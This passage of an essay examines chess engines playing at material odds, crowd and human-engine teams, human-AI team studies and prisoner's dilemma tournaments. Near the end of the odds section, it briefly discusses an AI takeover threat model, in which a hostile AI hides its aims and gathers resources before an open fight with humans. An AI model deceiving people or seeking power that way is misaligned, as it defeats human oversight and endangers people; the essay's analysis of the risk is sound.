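**Odds-specific networks.** In 2024 the developers retrained the network on games at knight odds. According to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Leela with contempt played these games against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network could therefore learn which positions tend to go well for a player who is a knight down against a humanlike opponent. It no longer needed the contempt setting to recognise positions that are difficult for a human.

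The retrained network still used an ordinary search. At queen odds, Leela played better as the number of simulations per move rose to about 800, then got worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) attributes the decline to the search concentrating more on the opponent's best replies as simulations increase, including replies that a human would miss.

Suppose an engine that is losing can make a safe move, with an expected score of 0.3, or set a trap. The trap scores 0.9 if the opponent makes the natural reply, but only 0.1 if they find the refutation. Early in the search, 80% of simulations follow the natural reply. An ordinary search then finds the refutation and directs nearly all further simulations to it, so its estimate for the trap falls towards 0.1 and the engine makes the safe move. Joshi's method fixes the proportions of replies after a small number of simulations, but still searches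 the engine's own moves in depth. Its estimate for the trap stays at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the engine sets the trap. This is the better choice only if the opponent falls for it more than a quarter of the time.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Simulations per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
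| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra calculation helped the engine a great deal when it had a realistic model of its opponent, but without one, going from 800 to 20,000 simulations reduced its wins by more than a quarter. The improvement against humans was smaller but still large, at about 150 rating points in online games.

titotal's result at queen odds would probably not survive a rematch. By December 2024, before search-contempt, Leela Chess Zero put the queen-odds bot at between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess's rating scale, depending on the time control. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in games of moderate length. Even with the bot at 2000, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of 9%, roughly the reverse of the 90% win rate against Stockfish.

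### The matches

Most of the matches below were fast. A time limit of 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the whole game and gains two seconds with every move. Leela usually took one or two seconds per move, whatever the limit. In the last two rows, Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights.

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
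|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 3+2 and other fast limits | 2, 2, 6 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 6, 7, 1 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 8½–½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 14–2 |
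| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | not given | 14–20 |
| March 2026 | Felix Xie | Queen for knight | 3+1 | not given | 32–25 |

People who work on the bots reported most of these results, but the games took place on Lichess, where anyone can look them up.

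The matches against Navara and Liang come closest to a controlled comparison of the knight-odds bot before and after its network was retrained. Navara faced the first version, which relied on contempt and an ordinary network. By Sadler's count, that version had already scored 92% in over 1,100 online games without its queen-side knight, but against much weaker opposition. Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, faced the retrained network nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in the games at 3+2, Leela scored 1½ out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. Under the Elo formula, a 25% score means playing 191 points below one's opponent and an 80% score means playing 241 points above, so Leela gained about 430 points with the same knight missing. The samples are tiny, but later results at 3+2 suggest that the improvement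 was real. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who provides hardware for the bots and tunes their settings, reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (May 2025) that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games before Nakamura's match, without winning any.

Nakamura did better with a larger handicap, but by less than he expected. He lost to the rook-odds bot even though he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. He had drawn an earlier match at queen odds, played at an even faster speed (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

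Benjamin, a former US champion who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its match with Kasparov, beat Leela in the first long match at knight odds. According to Kaufman's account, quoted in full in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 simulations per move, and Leela won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman thought the change might have helped but said it could be coincidence.

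The tournament in Jerusalem offers the best evidence at long time limits. Prize money gave the humans a reason to take the games seriously, and they played in one room, which made cheating difficult. They thought at ordinary boards and entered their moves online. Leela ran on two home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives Leela a performance rating of 2321 at rook odds, meaning the rating at which a player would have been expected to get exactly this result. The calculation starts from the score:

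(18 + 8/2) / 31 = 22/31 = 0.71

Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

The opponents' average rating was 2166, and adding 155 gives 2321. This is just above the 2300 required for the title of FIDE Master, which ranks below International Master.

This number comes from only 31 games, so luck could have changed it considerably. If the games were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2220 to 2460. The ratings may also understate the opponents' strength, and therefore Leela's performance, because 12 of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23 and young players often improve faster than their ratings. In two further games, Leela gave knight odds and won both, one against the field's top-rated player, an International Master rated 2463.

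In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's opponents started with six points more material than Leela, and the first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, at time limits such as 3+0 (three minutes each, with no time added per move). Kaufman therefore added one second per move, and Xiong then won the prize despite a losing record on his first day. Felix Xie, an International Master, came second with 25 points to Leela's 32, and no other participant came close to an even score.

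Kaufman opened a similar challenge at two-knight odds on 21 March 2026, with a time limit of 3+0. He considered two-knight odds a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. Another International Master, Kacper Drozdowski, had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

### What works against the engine

An engine that starts a piece down needs its opponent to make mistakes, so anything that makes those mistakes rarer or less damaging reduces its chances.

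More thinking time helps the weaker player hold on to a material advantage. In the queen-for-knight games, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and small errors add up over that many moves, as in ordinary chess. A player who throws away the win on one move in 100 has a 49% chance of getting through 70 moves safely. If extra thought halves the rate of mistakes, the chance rises to 70%, so a few seconds per move can decide a match. Adding one second per move in the queen-for-knight challenge lowered Leela's performance by more than a hundred rating points, though practice may explain some of the drop, because most of the slower games came later.

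Liang's match had the same pattern. He won one game and drew three at the slower time limits, then drew four and lost six at 3+2.

In 59 games at about 3+2 against players in the world's top 50, the rook-odds bot had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The developers' rule of thumb, 50 points for each doubling of thinking time, predicts a difference of only about 230 points, since a player who makes 60 moves has 5 minutes at 3+2 and 120 minutes at 90+30, or about 4.6 doublings. The Leela Chess Zero report cites a more usual estimate of 500 points between these time limits in normal chess, and suggests that the difference is larger in odds games. The comparison with Jerusalem is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different.

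In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objects that blitz games prove little because people make so many careless errors at that speed, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that strong players rarely agree to long matches for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He accepts that the bots' ratings would drop by several hundred points in longer games. Whittington's objection is fair for the most spectacular results, but the 22–9 score in Jerusalem came from games with a slower time limit than he asked for. The long games also favour the humans in a way that ordinary chess does not, because Leela keeps moving at blitz speed.

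Exchanging pieces helps the human for the reason titotal gave. Kaufman points out that a lead of 9 to 8 becomes 5 to 4 once each side has lost four points' worth of pieces, so the player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent. Leela will retreat a piece to a worse square to avoid an exchange. It also heads for unusual pawn structures that humans have little experience with. Exchanges also leave fewer combinations for the human to overlook. One person who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in their life lost repeatedly at queen odds, but won within nine attempts at odds of both bishops and both knights. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that they could check each one.

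Stronger opponents make fewer mistakes and find exchanges that weaker ones miss. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 75% against untitled players and 68% against titled ones. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, which compares each move with an engine's choice, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela's performance rating was still higher against the titled players, at 2417. The tournament report attributes this to Leela's tendency to draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accepted these early draws, while stronger players played on and often lost.

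This readiness to draw is a weakness that people can exploit. Pablo Restrepo, who describes himself as a street fighter rather than a master, played 14 games at rook odds after Nakamura's match and reported five draws and nine losses. In several of the draws he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares, sometimes for dozens of moves, while Leela failed to break through. The Lichess post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how its author prepared an old opening line and beat the knight-odds bot with it. An engine that departs from best play to exploit typical humans can do badly against an untypical one.

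### The games online

By December 2025 the odds bots had played over a million games, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. Jeremy Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025) uses games by the bot that accepts the widest range of handicaps, from playing without two knights to playing without a queen and both rooks. Gillen sorted the games by handicap, speed and the human's Lichess rating, and plotted how often the humans won in each group. He found that Leela overcame huge disadvantages more often than not, though he thinks the data make it look stronger than it is.

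He tends to win slightly more often than people with his rating do in the data, and suggests two reasons. People may copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Also, people who start winning consistently stop or move on to a harder challenge, while those who are losing find the challenge interesting and carry on.

The second bias arises because weaker players stay longer and so contribute more games to the data. Suppose two people have the same rating, but one has an 80% chance of beating Leela in each game and the other has a 20% chance. Each plays until they win once and then moves on. The stronger player needs 1.25 games on average and the weaker one needs 5, so together they win 2 games out of 6.25, or 32%. A person picked at random from the pair has a 50% chance of winning their first game.

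A reader of Gillen's post added that people may resign too easily, since the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. Individual players can also distort the results for smaller groups. One person with a rating in the 1400s played more than a thousand games at the largest handicap, which produced a spike in the graph. When another reader asked for a single rating at each handicap, Gillen fitted curves to the results but warned that his estimates were probably a couple of hundred points too high. The prize games and the Jerusalem tournament avoid several of these biases, so they are better evidence despite their small numbers.

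Some people learn to beat the bots with practice. One strong player, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, lost his first few games at queen odds but kept playing until, after about 70 games, he had won more than half. Leela does not adapt to its opponent. Its developers trained it against a general imitation of human play, and Gillen suggests that it could improve if it used each opponent's past games to predict their mistakes, though he expects only a moderate gain from such changes. According to a forum post by Uri Blass, which Ajedrecista (2025) quotes, members of the Leela team are more optimistic and believe that the engine will one day beat top humans at rook odds with 90 minutes each, although it could not do so in October 2025.

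### The price of a piece

If skill and material traded at a fixed rate, one could say how many rating points a queen is worth. The estimates disagree widely:

| Players and conditions | Extra material | Worth in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| titotal v Stockfish 14 | Queen | about 2,800 |
| titotal v Stockfish 14 | Rook | about 1,650 |
| International Masters with an extra knight | Knight | about 1,000 |
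| Kaufman's students, rated around 1800, v Kaufman | Knight | about 600 |
| Typical eight-year-olds | Knight | about 50 |
| Leela's odds bot, December 2024 | Queen instead of knight | about 420 |
| Leela at 90+30, late 2025 | Rook instead of knight | about 200 |

For the first two rows, titotal worked out what rating would have produced the same results with equal armies, and the table shows that rating minus 1100. The next three rows come from Kaufman, whom titotal quotes. Kaufman's explanation is that weak players lose pieces so often that one extra knight at the start hardly matters, whereas a strong player will keep the knight and win with it. Skill and resources are partly complements, since a queen is worth most to someone who knows how to use it. titotal notes that this is why their father could beat them at queen odds when they were a child, while Stockfish could not do so now.

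The last two rows show only how much more a larger handicap weakens Leela. Leela Chess Zero estimated that each point of material was worth roughly 70 rating points, and a queen is worth six more points of material than a knight. The Jerusalem report estimates that, at 90+30, Leela would break even with an International Master rated about 2400 if it gave rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it gave knight odds.

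The size of the handicap that can be overcome also depends on the engine. Leela Chess Zero gained around 430 rating points between the Navara and Liang matches, equivalent to about six points of material on its scale. Its developers had found room for improvement that Stockfish's results did not reveal, because Stockfish was already playing extremely well by the standard its search used. An experiment with one engine can therefore show that the engine overcomes a given handicap, but it can't show that a better engine would fail. The bots still have limits. Benjamin beat Leela at knight odds in slow games, and Xiong beat it in fast ones after it had given up a queen for a knight.

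These results support titotal's claim that a large enough advantage beats a more intelligent opponent, but they also show that nobody can confidently guess in advance how large it has to be. They can't be used to measure the value of resources in conflicts outside chess, where there is no agreed unit. titotal thought that humans at war with an AI would need far more than 30% extra people to match the advantage of a queen, since generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that humans caught early would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and might face the combined armed forces of the world. titotal gives no way to weigh these factors against each other, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

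In chess, researchers can remove a rook, change nothing else and repeat the game thousands of times. The human players know from the first move that they are in a contest, who their opponent is and how far ahead they are. Several readers of titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would try to keep people from knowing these things, and would avoid an open fight until it had built up its resources. If it succeeded, the handicap at the start of the fight would depend on the AI's skill, whereas the rules of an odds game fix it in advance. Odds games may also overstate the handicap an AI could overcome outside chess. Leela's developers could train it against an imitation of human play because people had left records of an enormous number of games under the same rules. No comparable record exists of humans defending themselves against a superhuman AI.

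## Can many weaker players together, or a human with a machine, beat a stronger one?

The rules of chess forbid help during a game, but organisers sometimes suspend this rule. Crowds have voted on moves against world champions, and players have competed in tournaments with the help of engines. Nearly all members of such a team want the same result, so these events test how well people pool judgement.

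### Crowds against champions

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, began a game on a Microsoft website against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote. Krush and Regan (1999) describe the procedure in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*. Kasparov moved every other day. Four young coaches, among them the 15-year-old Irina Krush, each posted a recommended reply. The public then had 18 hours to vote, and the World played the move with the most votes. Both sides used engines. More than 50,000 people took part over four months, and Kasparov won in 62 moves. He later said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

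Magnus Carlsen played a similar game on Chess.com in April and May 2025, with the pieces on the back rank shuffled so that nobody could rely on memorised openings. The organisers predicted in Chess.com's *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match Starting April 4!* (2025) that he would "almost definitely" win. The crowd had 24 hours for each move and five coaches to advise it. Chess.com's general rules ban engine help, though the ban would be hard to enforce on so many people playing at home. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the crowd forced a draw on move 32 by repeating the position three times.

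Other crowds have done worse. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024, although they had four coaches (Green, *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*). In November 2024 the grandmaster Hans Niemann won a much faster game against a crowd that had an engine to advise it (World Chess, *Hans Niemann vs. You*). In the autumn of 2025 Levy Rozman, an International Master and popular chess presenter, checkmated the largest crowd so far (TarjeiJS, *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*).

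| Year | Opponent | Size of crowd | Advice | Crowd's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kasparov | over 50,000 | Four coaches, engines | Lost in 62 moves |
| 2024 | Anand | nearly 70,000 | Four coaches | Lost in 24 |
| 2024 | Niemann | 106,638 | Engine moves of mixed quality | Lost in 71 |
| 2025 | Carlsen | 143,000 | Five coaches | Drew in 32 |
| 2025 | Rozman | 225,054 | Coaches | Lost in 41 |

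The biggest crowd lost to Rozman, the only opponent in the table who isn't a grandmaster, so numbers alone don't explain much. A crowd's strength is also hard to rate. Anand, while still champion, drew with about 5,000 Chess.com members, but he was playing 19 other people at the same time. In *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, Rensch suggested, based on earlier vote matches, that the site's crowds played at 2650 or better. Under the Elo formula, an International Master rated 2400 should score only 19% against such an opponent. Rozman's win is a single game, but it suggests the estimate may be too high.

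A crowd can beat a stronger player, at least with the help of chess engines. In 2007, a team of volunteers on the website Chessgames.com beat Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess. The volunteers were allowed to use engines, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the win themselves.

### Why voting can help

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a position offers two plausible moves, one better than the other, and each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. Suppose also that the voters decide independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The number of correct votes will then average 60.6, with a standard deviation of

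√(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer people vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average. That happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right 98% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. With three voters the majority would be right 65% of the time, and with eleven it would be right 75% of the time.

The difference grows over a game. In 40 such choices, a crowd of 101 would get every one right a little under half the time, while a single voter would have about one chance in 750 million of doing so.

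The people in real crowds are far from independent. In Kasparov's 1999 match against the World, about 5,000 people were soon voting, but *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90 to 95% of them saw only the moves the coaches recommended. If everyone copies one coach, the crowd plays only as well as that coach, however many people vote.

The World played so well against Kasparov mainly because its stronger members shared their analysis. Between 10 and 20 people became regular, respected analysts on the match's discussion board. Krush collected their ideas and her own into a growing tree of variations, so people didn't have to repeat each other's work. She found the World's tenth move, which was new to chess and which Kasparov called great, and asked another coach to support it in the vote. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the fifteenth move, and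 the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman persuaded Krush to consider the sixteenth more seriously.

This method needs one person to find a good move and others to check it, which is often easier than finding it. The voters must then follow the people who checked, but the typical voter does not have to be right more than half the time. In 1999 the voters did this from the 10th move to the 50th, choosing Krush's recommendation every time. On move 18 her choice won the vote by 43% to 35%, although the three other coaches all preferred the same alternative.

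### Why crowds still lose

Suppose voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but positions differ. In four positions out of five, each voter has a 70% chance of being right, while in the fifth a tempting mistake cuts that chance to 20%. A crowd of 101 will almost always be right in the easier positions and almost never in the deceptive ones, so it will be right 80% of the time instead of 98%. A crowd of 225,000 would do no better, because in the deceptive positions extra voters only make the majority more certain to choose the mistake.

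Anand seems to have looked for such positions. The Spectator's *End of the world* praises his choice of an unclear opening that gave the crowd many ways to go wrong. On move 14 the voters took a pawn with their queen, which also defended another pawn and attacked a third. Anand replied with a queen move that began a winning attack on their king, and he checkmated them nine moves later.

Carlsen's opponents avoided something similar as much by luck as by judgement. On move 5, 35% of them voted for a natural bishop move that attacked his knight but lost a piece. The alternative won by 700 votes. Dane Mattson (Fischwitsch), one of the coaches, recalls in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* that the losing move led the early voting until a large effort in the team's discussion reversed the vote.

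The coaches then spent several moves talking the crowd out of a pawn advance that would attack Carlsen's queen for one move but permanently weaken the crowd's own position. On move 12 the crowd played it anyway, perhaps for bad reasons. Mattson called the move "tragic", and Carlsen was at first pleased to see it, but he later realised that it was quite good.

Rozman's opponents fared worse. They developed what Mattson called "capturing fever", and the team discussion did not stop it. On move 16 they nearly voted for a pawn advance that would have been a serious error, and on move 17 they played it. They recovered with a creative move that won the vote by 17, but fell into a trap on move 21.

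A crowd also finds it hard to carry out a plan. Carlsen's 143,000 opponents cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so the average participant voted on only three or four of them. One group may choose a move to prepare for the next, and a largely different group may then choose something else. By the middle of the game, the coaches were discussing Carlsen's likely replies and agreeing on answers in advance, so that the preferred move would have support as soon as voting opened.

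The voting rule made coordination more important, since a move could win without a majority. For example, a blunder with 35% of the vote would beat two sound moves with 32.5% each. In 1999, after Krush and a colleague had recommended the same tenth move, Microsoft asked the coaches not to coordinate their recommendations. On both the 15th and 16th moves, the four coaches then each recommended a different move.

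Participants did not always share the same aim. When a draw was available against Carlsen, some wanted to play on and risk losing because they might never face him again, according to Daily Sabah's *Magnus Carlsen held to draw in epic battle against 'The World'*. Near the end of the 1999 game, one participant showed how weak the voting system was by single-handedly supplying 5% of the vote for a move. A few moves later, disgruntled voters chose to give away their queen in protest, and Microsoft cancelled the vote because people had voted more than once.

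The World made its decisive mistake against Kasparov on move 54, when voters followed Krush and the discussion board in giving up a pawn. The French coach Étienne Bacrot had proposed a queen move that would have held the draw. Voters had nearly always followed Krush, and her record gave them good reason to trust her in general, but they couldn't tell from it that Bacrot was right this time. The engines of 1999 misjudged this kind of endgame, and the databases of perfectly solved endgames covered positions with at most five pieces, while seven were still on the board. Many of the World's members blamed the defeat on a late email containing Krush's recommendation for move 58, when a different move won the vote. Later computer analysis shows that her move would have lost too.

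In the game against Niemann, the crowd had access to good advice but often didn't use it. On every turn, a system based on Stockfish offered moves at grandmaster, advanced and amateur level, and voters had 30 seconds to choose. World Chess' *Historic chess record at Web Summit 2024* says that they picked the grandmaster-level move almost half the time, compared with the third of the time expected from choosing at random.

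### A human with an engine

In 1998 Kasparov also played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer, to see what a strong player could do with a machine as a partner. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation, since Topalov now had the same protection against tactical mistakes.

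In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of human and computer help. Several grandmasters entered with engines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who were rated about 1700 and 1400 and ran engines on three computers at once. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines to examine positions deeply. He concludes that weak players with machines and a better process were superior both to a strong computer alone and to strong players with machines but a worse process.

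People often cite this striking result as evidence that humans and AI will do best together, but it comes from one tournament decided by a small number of games, and nobody repeated it with the same engines and different people. The winners may have had a better process, better hardware or some luck. The engines of 2005 also had weaknesses that an attentive amateur could work around, for example by comparing several engines and investigating the positions where their analyses differed.

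Whether that still pays depends on how often the engine is wrong. Suppose the human can only accept the engine's move or replace it. Let *e* be the share of important positions in which the engine chooses a bad move. The human notices and corrects a share *h* of those errors, but also replaces a share *f* of the engine's good moves with bad ones. The team's error rate is then

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

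If a human corrects half of the engine's errors and spoils one good move in 50, then h = 0.5 and f = 0.02.

| Engine's error rate alone | Errors left uncorrected | Errors the human adds | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.99% | 2.24% |

The same human makes the weaker engine slightly better and the stronger one more than four times as likely to err. The stronger engine makes fewer mistakes for the human to correct, but the human has just as many chances to interfere with a good move. The partnership improves on the engine only if *eh* is greater than *(1 − e)f*. In other words, a partner helps only if it knows something the stronger player lacks and the team can tell when to listen to it.

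As engines have improved, nearly all games in top-level correspondence chess have come to end in draws, as most games between the best engines do. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. They can choose the opening, decide which lines to give more computer time, and compare the evaluations of several programs. These are the skills that Kasparov praised in the winners of 2005.

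The humans may still contribute something despite the draws. An expert may steer the game towards positions that are difficult for engines, but an opponent with a modern engine makes so few losing mistakes that this rarely changes the result. Correspondence chess results can therefore hardly show whether one human or process is better than another.

A human can still help an engine that has a systematic fault. Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman Go program by capturing rings of stones. As the program's partner, he could have prevented such defeats, because he knew about this weakness and could recognise the positions in which it mattered. For most of the game, though, he would have done best to let the program choose the moves.

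### Human-AI teams outside chess

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the idea more widely in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

Teams of a human and an AI system did better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. A company whose staff work better with an AI system may therefore still be getting less than it would from the system by itself.

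The average effect combines two different results, which fit the condition above. When humans alone did better than the AI alone, the two together scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the humans. When the AI alone did better, the two together scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, so the people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

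Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since the bird-watchers must have accepted help mainly where they needed it. However, the pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and in how people worked with the AI. Very few experiments assigned each partner in advance the part of the work it did best. Results looked better for creative work, such as writing, than for decisions, but only about a tenth of the data concerned creative work, and the average gain there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

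Trials with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have produced similar failures. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers' carefully written instructions may explain part of its lead, but the doctors with GPT-4 evidently gained very little from a tool that did better on the test than they did.

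Bean and colleagues found a larger gap among the general public in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and how urgently to seek care. When given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Some of those consulting the models left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not adopt it.

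Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier. A more capable model might ask for the missing symptoms, and people may get better at using these models with practice. But the formula gives no reason to expect human corrections to become more valuable as models improve. If the model makes fewer mistakes and people are no better at spotting them, a person who overrules it will more often be wrong. The person can still contribute information that the model has no other way to get, such as where a patient feels pain.

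## What wins in games where players need each other?

Chess players want opposite results, while the members of a voting crowd mostly want the same one. Researchers have studied the prisoner's dilemma, which appeared earlier as a swap of parcels, more than any other game between these extremes. In the usual version, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the game theorists' term for cheating. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

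### Winning matches and scoring points

A player who meets an opponent only once does best by defecting. If the same two players meet many times, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, and the best way to play is much less obvious. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against each of the other entries, 200 against a copy of itself and 200 against a program that chose its moves at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points.

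Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never outscore an opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so, and can therefore collect a 5 only after the opponent has collected one. At best it ties, and otherwise it finishes five points behind. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, went back to Axelrod's results and counted how many matches each program had won:

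| Program | Average points per match | Rank on points | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 1 | 0 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 2 | 11 |
| Feld | 328 | 11 | 12 |

Feld won more matches than any other program and finished eleventh. It beat tit-for-tat by 285 to 280, but each would have scored 600 if they had cooperated throughout. A program can win without giving up so many points. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is the score if both cooperate for 198 rounds and the program then defects in the last two. Across all 15 programs, the number of wins was essentially unrelated to the number of points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that beat more opponents tended to score fewer points (a correlation of −0.45).

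Tit-for-tat's success also depended partly on Axelrod's rules. Rapoport and colleagues used the same scores to calculate who would have won a two-stage tournament, in which the winners of three groups of five meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. But the eight programs that Axelrod called "nice", because they did not defect first (at least until the very end), won 99.7% between them.

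Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs, without giving them the length of each match, and tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of a cycle of retaliation, won 31%, so a different program might have won Axelrod's tournament with other random numbers.

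The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants had seen the results of the first tournament, and many had written programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. Overall, the programs cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, tit-for-tat lost its lead and Borufsen's program, now the best of the original entries, came 16th. Most of the top places went to strategies produced by learning algorithms, which cooperated with one another but exploited weaker programs.

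Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two copies of it are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating, with one scoring 5 and the other 0 each round. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. In the rerun with a 1% chance of such mistakes, tit-for-tat finished outside the top ten.

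A good strategy in iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments has to work out what kind of opponent it has met, which takes some skill. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes thousands of tournaments that tested 195 strategies. The successful ones were reciprocal, clever, adaptable and slightly envious, and they cooperated about as much as the programs around them did.

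### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can get more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation without having to outguess the opponent. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, some strategies that look only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average scores. An extortioner uses this to fix how the players divide everything above the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection. For example, one of Press and Dyson's strategies enforces

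extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

by cooperating with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the opponent gives in and always cooperates. Let *f* be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. In the long run

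f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f)

which gives f = 7/11. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73, and the opponent averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91. An opponent who always defects ends up with 1, and so does the extortioner. Against an extortioner who will never change, then, the opponent earns most by always cooperating.

But an opponent who refuses loses only 0.91 points a round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. The opponent can therefore gain by holding out if the extortioner might back down. When two extortioners meet, they can satisfy both of their equations only if each scores 1.

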